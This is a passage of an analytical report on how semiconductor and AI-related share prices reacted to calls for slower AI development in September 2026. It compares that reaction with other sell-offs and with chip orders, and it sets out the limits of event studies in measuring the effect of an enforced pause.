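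| Foundry | TSMC 3.4% |
| Memory | Samsung 4.0%, Micron 5.3%, SK Hynix 6.3% |
| Factory and test equipment | Applied Materials over 7%, ASML 7.3%, Lam Research over 8%, Teradyne 13.3% |
| Optical links | Coherent 12.7%, Corning 13.7% |

Broadcom and Marvell shares did worse than Nvidia's, which suggests that investors did not expect spending to move from GPUs to custom inference chips. The comparison is an imperfect test, however, because both companies also sell networking chips and would sell fewer of them if laboratories stopped building very large clusters.

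Shares in equipment and optical companies may have fallen furthest because these companies depend most on expansion: equipment makers on the expansion of chip factories, and optical companies on the expansion of very large training clusters.

But these shares may swing more than others in any sell-off. Falls in the shares of two other companies in the index support this explanation, because neither company depends much on large training runs. GlobalFoundries, which gave up making leading-edge chips in 2018, fell more than 7%, and Skyworks, which mainly makes radio chips for phones, fell 10.3%.

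The September fall can also be compared with the one on 1 July 2026, when the SOX fell 6.3% for reasons unrelated to a slowdown. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Applied Materials and Lam fell roughly 10%, apparently on that day, or about 1.6 times as much as the index. At the same ratio, they would have lost about 9% on 14 September. Both lost slightly less, so the calls for a slowdown do not seem to have hurt them more than an ordinary sell-off would. Micron lost more than 10% on 1 July but only 5.3% in September, which fits the view that inference would still need memory.

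This comparison is rough. Constantin lists some of the shares that fell most in July, so their usual ratio to the index is probably lower than 1.6. If the 10% falls covered both days of that sell-off, the ratio was only about 0.9, and the equipment makers' losses in September were unusually large after all.

The expansion explanation is more plausible for optical suppliers. Shares in Corning, which makes optical fibre as well as glass for phones and laboratories, fell 13.7%, according to 金融界. A training slowdown would not affect the glass, so investors must have become much more pessimistic about fibre, unless they were mainly selling because the share price had risen too far.

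### Why some chip buyers gained

Alphabet rose 3.1% on the day, Meta 2.7% and Microsoft 2.0%, while Amazon fell 1.3%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, these companies could stop adding data centres and still collect revenue from the ones they had. He compared this to when Amazon cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow rose sharply because it kept using the ones it had.

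Luria thought investors expected cloud companies to delay or cancel chip purchases. But Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those developers would then have a strong reason to keep buying chips.

Amazon's fall fits Ives's explanation slightly better. Amazon is one of the largest buyers of AI hardware, so it had much to gain from lower spending, but it also rents computing to Anthropic and would lose if Anthropic needed less. Alphabet rents computing to Anthropic too, but develops leading models of its own. Four share prices on one day are too little evidence to choose between the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

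### From September to December

The September fall was brief. TMTPost reported that by the close on 17 September, Intel was above its pre-essay price, Nvidia and Arm were roughly back to theirs, and TSMC was 0.7% below its own. If the wider market ended those four days about where it began, Nvidia's total abnormal return was close to zero.

TMTPost attributes the recovery mainly to lower bond yields but also mentions news about demand. Jensen Huang said Nvidia's chip sales would double in the next year, and Nebius, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, announced price increases averaging about 20% from 1 October. Nebius would have had little reason to raise prices if it had expected laboratories to give up rented chips.

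The SOX closed at about 11,130 on 14 September and rose nearly 19% to 13,218 by 6 October. It then fell for eight sessions in a row to 11,137 on 16 October, almost the same level as on 14 September (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026)). EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) links the October slide to the cost of financing AI, as the ten-year bond yield passed 5%.

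On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the SOX fell 12.25%, twice as much as on 14 September. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) reports fears that Democratic victories would bring tighter limits on data centre construction. Investors would have good reason to fear such limits more than slower model development, because new chips need data centres to house them.

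The timing makes this explanation less convincing. *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that technology shares had risen just after the election, and *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that nobody had announced bad news. The S&P 500 also fell 4.4% that day. If chip shares usually move more than about 1.6 times as much as the market, their abnormal return was worse on 14 September. But falling chip shares caused much of the market's fall in November, so subtracting the market's movement hides part of the effect.

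By 30 November, the SOX had fallen more than 10% in each of two consecutive months, for the first time since 2008. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 25% in November and Broadcom less than 1%. A bet on custom accelerators probably doesn't explain the difference, because Marvell, which like Broadcom helps large buyers design their own chips, fell 26%. Nvidia also had particular problems that month, including a change of chief executive. The SOX rose 14% on 23 November, which *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) links to the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Huang. The index fell 7.9% the next day.

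OpenAI's leaders repeated their call for common limits on 30 November. The SOX rose 2.7% that day and another 4.7% the next. Investors already knew that the laboratories favoured some kind of limit, so they may have learned little from the statement.

On 4 December, the index fell 6.4% to 9,362, about 16% below its level on the day of the September sell-off. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, almost 20% below its internal target. If that report caused the fall, weak revenue at one laboratory worried chip investors about as much as calls for a slowdown from three laboratory leaders. That would make sense if investors expected revenue from inference to pay for most future chips.

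### Orders and spending after the essay

TMTPost reports that no company had announced cuts to its spending or chip orders by 18 September. In October, TSMC said demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for the slowdown, kept its plans to buy computing. TMTPost cites an estimate that Anthropic had signed deals worth up to $517 billion in the previous 11 months. Anthropic's later filings showed $900.9 billion of commitments, although the two totals may not cover the same contracts.

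Worldwide chip sales reached $172.6 billion in September, 147% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). Third-quarter sales were 24% higher than in the second quarter. But buyers had ordered most of these chips months before the essay, so the figures are weak evidence about its effect.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are better evidence, because they reflect what it expects to sell. They rose by $111 billion, or 40%, in the quarter to 25 October, which included the first six weeks after the essay. Nvidia may have negotiated some of those contracts earlier, but it evidently did not expect the calls for a slowdown to reduce demand much.

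Chip orders thus rose that autumn while chipmakers' share prices fell. Investors may have foreseen weaker demand that had not yet shown up in orders. They may also have marked down the shares because of interest rates and earlier overpricing, while demand for chips stayed strong.

### The analysts' case for continued demand

Before markets opened on 14 September, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers expected share prices to fall briefly, with little long-term effect. According to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), the research firm Bernstein argued that slowing down is different from pausing, that inference now drives more of the demand for AI chips, and that demand exceeds supply. Liu's *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (2026) reported that chip industry sources also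 expected demand to keep rising.

金融界 distinguished between releasing models later, training them on a smaller scale and spending less on data centres. A later release might not free any chips, because the developer has already trained the model and safety tests also need computing. Fewer training runs don't always need fewer chips either. In 金融界's example, a laboratory switches from training four models a year on 100,000 GPUs each to training two on 200,000 GPUs each. If each run takes as long as before, the total computation is the same. 金融界 therefore advised investors to watch cloud companies' spending plans.

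The earlier spending estimates for the whole market support Bernstein's point about inference, but those for Anthropic don't, because it spends most of its computing budget on research.

Pessimists reply that chip companies' share prices depend on growth, which the queue for chips would not guarantee. According to TMTPost, they argue that much of the demand for the newest chips comes from ever larger training runs, so in a slowdown buyers would be in less of a hurry to get the latest and most expensive hardware, even though existing data centres would still fill up.

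### Huang's dissent and the speakers' interests

Huang opposed the calls to slow down. The day after the sell-off, he and Amodei spoke at the same conference in San Francisco. Huang argued that safety is an engineering problem, that companies can keep a product off the market until they have tested it properly, and that speed and safety do not conflict (정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*). He also said that "we don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

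Huang's position seems to have hardened. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Between the two statements, Nvidia's share price fell because of a proposal for a slowdown. Nvidia also has supply contracts to honour, so Huang has an obvious interest in fast development.

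The people calling for a slowdown had interests too.

- Amodei was preparing to sell Anthropic's shares to the public. A common limit could protect his company from competitors, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that the proposal would concentrate power in Anthropic and block open models. But slower growth would also make Anthropic's computing contracts harder to pay for. At the conference, Amodei said that current uses captured only 5–10% of AI's potential value, so the market could keep growing.

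- Sam Altman gave safety as a reason for delaying OpenAI's share sale until 2027. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already considering a delay because of its valuation, TMTPost notes.

- Elon Musk's SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic and develops competing models. It could lose rent in a slowdown but gain time to catch up.

Some analysts suspected that the laboratories wanted a respectable reason to spend less as the returns from training declined. That seems less likely because Anthropic and OpenAI kept committing money to chips in later contracts.

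Banks and research firms also earn money when clients trade, and many clients own chip shares. These interests don't make a forecast wrong. The most useful statements are those that carry a financial risk for the speaker or that others can check, such as Nebius's price increase and Nvidia's supply contracts.

### DeepSeek and the July sell-off

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported a cost of less than $6 million for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and investors feared that laboratories would need far fewer chips. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 fell about 1.5%. With a β of 1.5, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −15%, more than five times as large as on 14 September.

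Chip purchases then rose. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, well above their 2024 spending. Nvidia's shares did not return to their earlier price until about June, partly because new US tariffs pushed them down again in April. Developers had used cheaper training methods to build better models and serve more customers. A legal limit on training runs would prevent part of that response, because developers could not spend the savings on a larger run.

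The July 2026 sell-off came after reports of cheaper inference and of spare computing capacity at Meta. The SOX lost more than 11% in two days, after rising more than 80% in the first half of the year. Constantin describes the fall as investors moving money from companies that build AI infrastructure to companies that sell AI software. The Dow Jones index of large American companies reached a record on the second day, so investors were not selling shares across the market.

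| Date | News that observers linked to the fall | Fall in the SOX |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Cheaper training at DeepSeek | about 9% |
| 1–2 July 2026 | Cheaper inference, spare capacity, a move into software | about 11% over two days |
| 14 September 2026 | Calls for slower AI development | 5.9% |
| 5 November 2026 | Possible limits on data centres | 12.3% |
| 4 December 2026 | Flat revenue at OpenAI | 6.4% |

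The calls for a slowdown caused the smallest fall in the table. Investors may have thought a slowdown would do little harm to chipmakers or was unlikely to happen.

### Why prices cannot show the effect of an enforced pause

A share price combines how likely investors think an event is with how much damage they think it would do. If nothing else changes,

abnormal return = change in probability × change in the company's value if the event happens.

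Nvidia's −2.6% return could mean that investors thought a pause had become about 5 percentage points more likely and would halve the company's value. It could also mean that they thought a pause had become 26 points more likely and would reduce the company's value by 10%.

Investors had good reason to think an enforced pause was unlikely. President Trump rejected new limits, and Luria said that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. The September fall in share prices therefore reflects a small change in the likelihood of several policies, most of which would let companies keep buying chips.

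A fall in share prices also doesn't show whether investors expect profits to be delayed or lost. At a discount rate of 10%, profits that arrive a year late are worth about 9% less today. If investors were certain of the outcome, a 2.6% fall could mean that they expected Nvidia to lose 2.6% of its future profits permanently or to receive about 29% of them a year late. A factory owner would respond very differently to the two cases. Share prices also reflect profits rather than the number of chips sold, so Nvidia's shares would fall if it kept every customer but had to cut chip prices.

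A surprise vote on an enforceable rule, such as SB 27 in California, would be a better subject for an event study. Investors would know which uses of chips the rule restricted and when it took effect, and a betting market on the bill could show how much its chances had changed. Share prices of optical suppliers, equipment makers and memory companies would each help show which purchases investors expected to disappear. The study would still measure investors' forecasts, and their forecasts of chip demand after DeepSeek's release were badly wrong.
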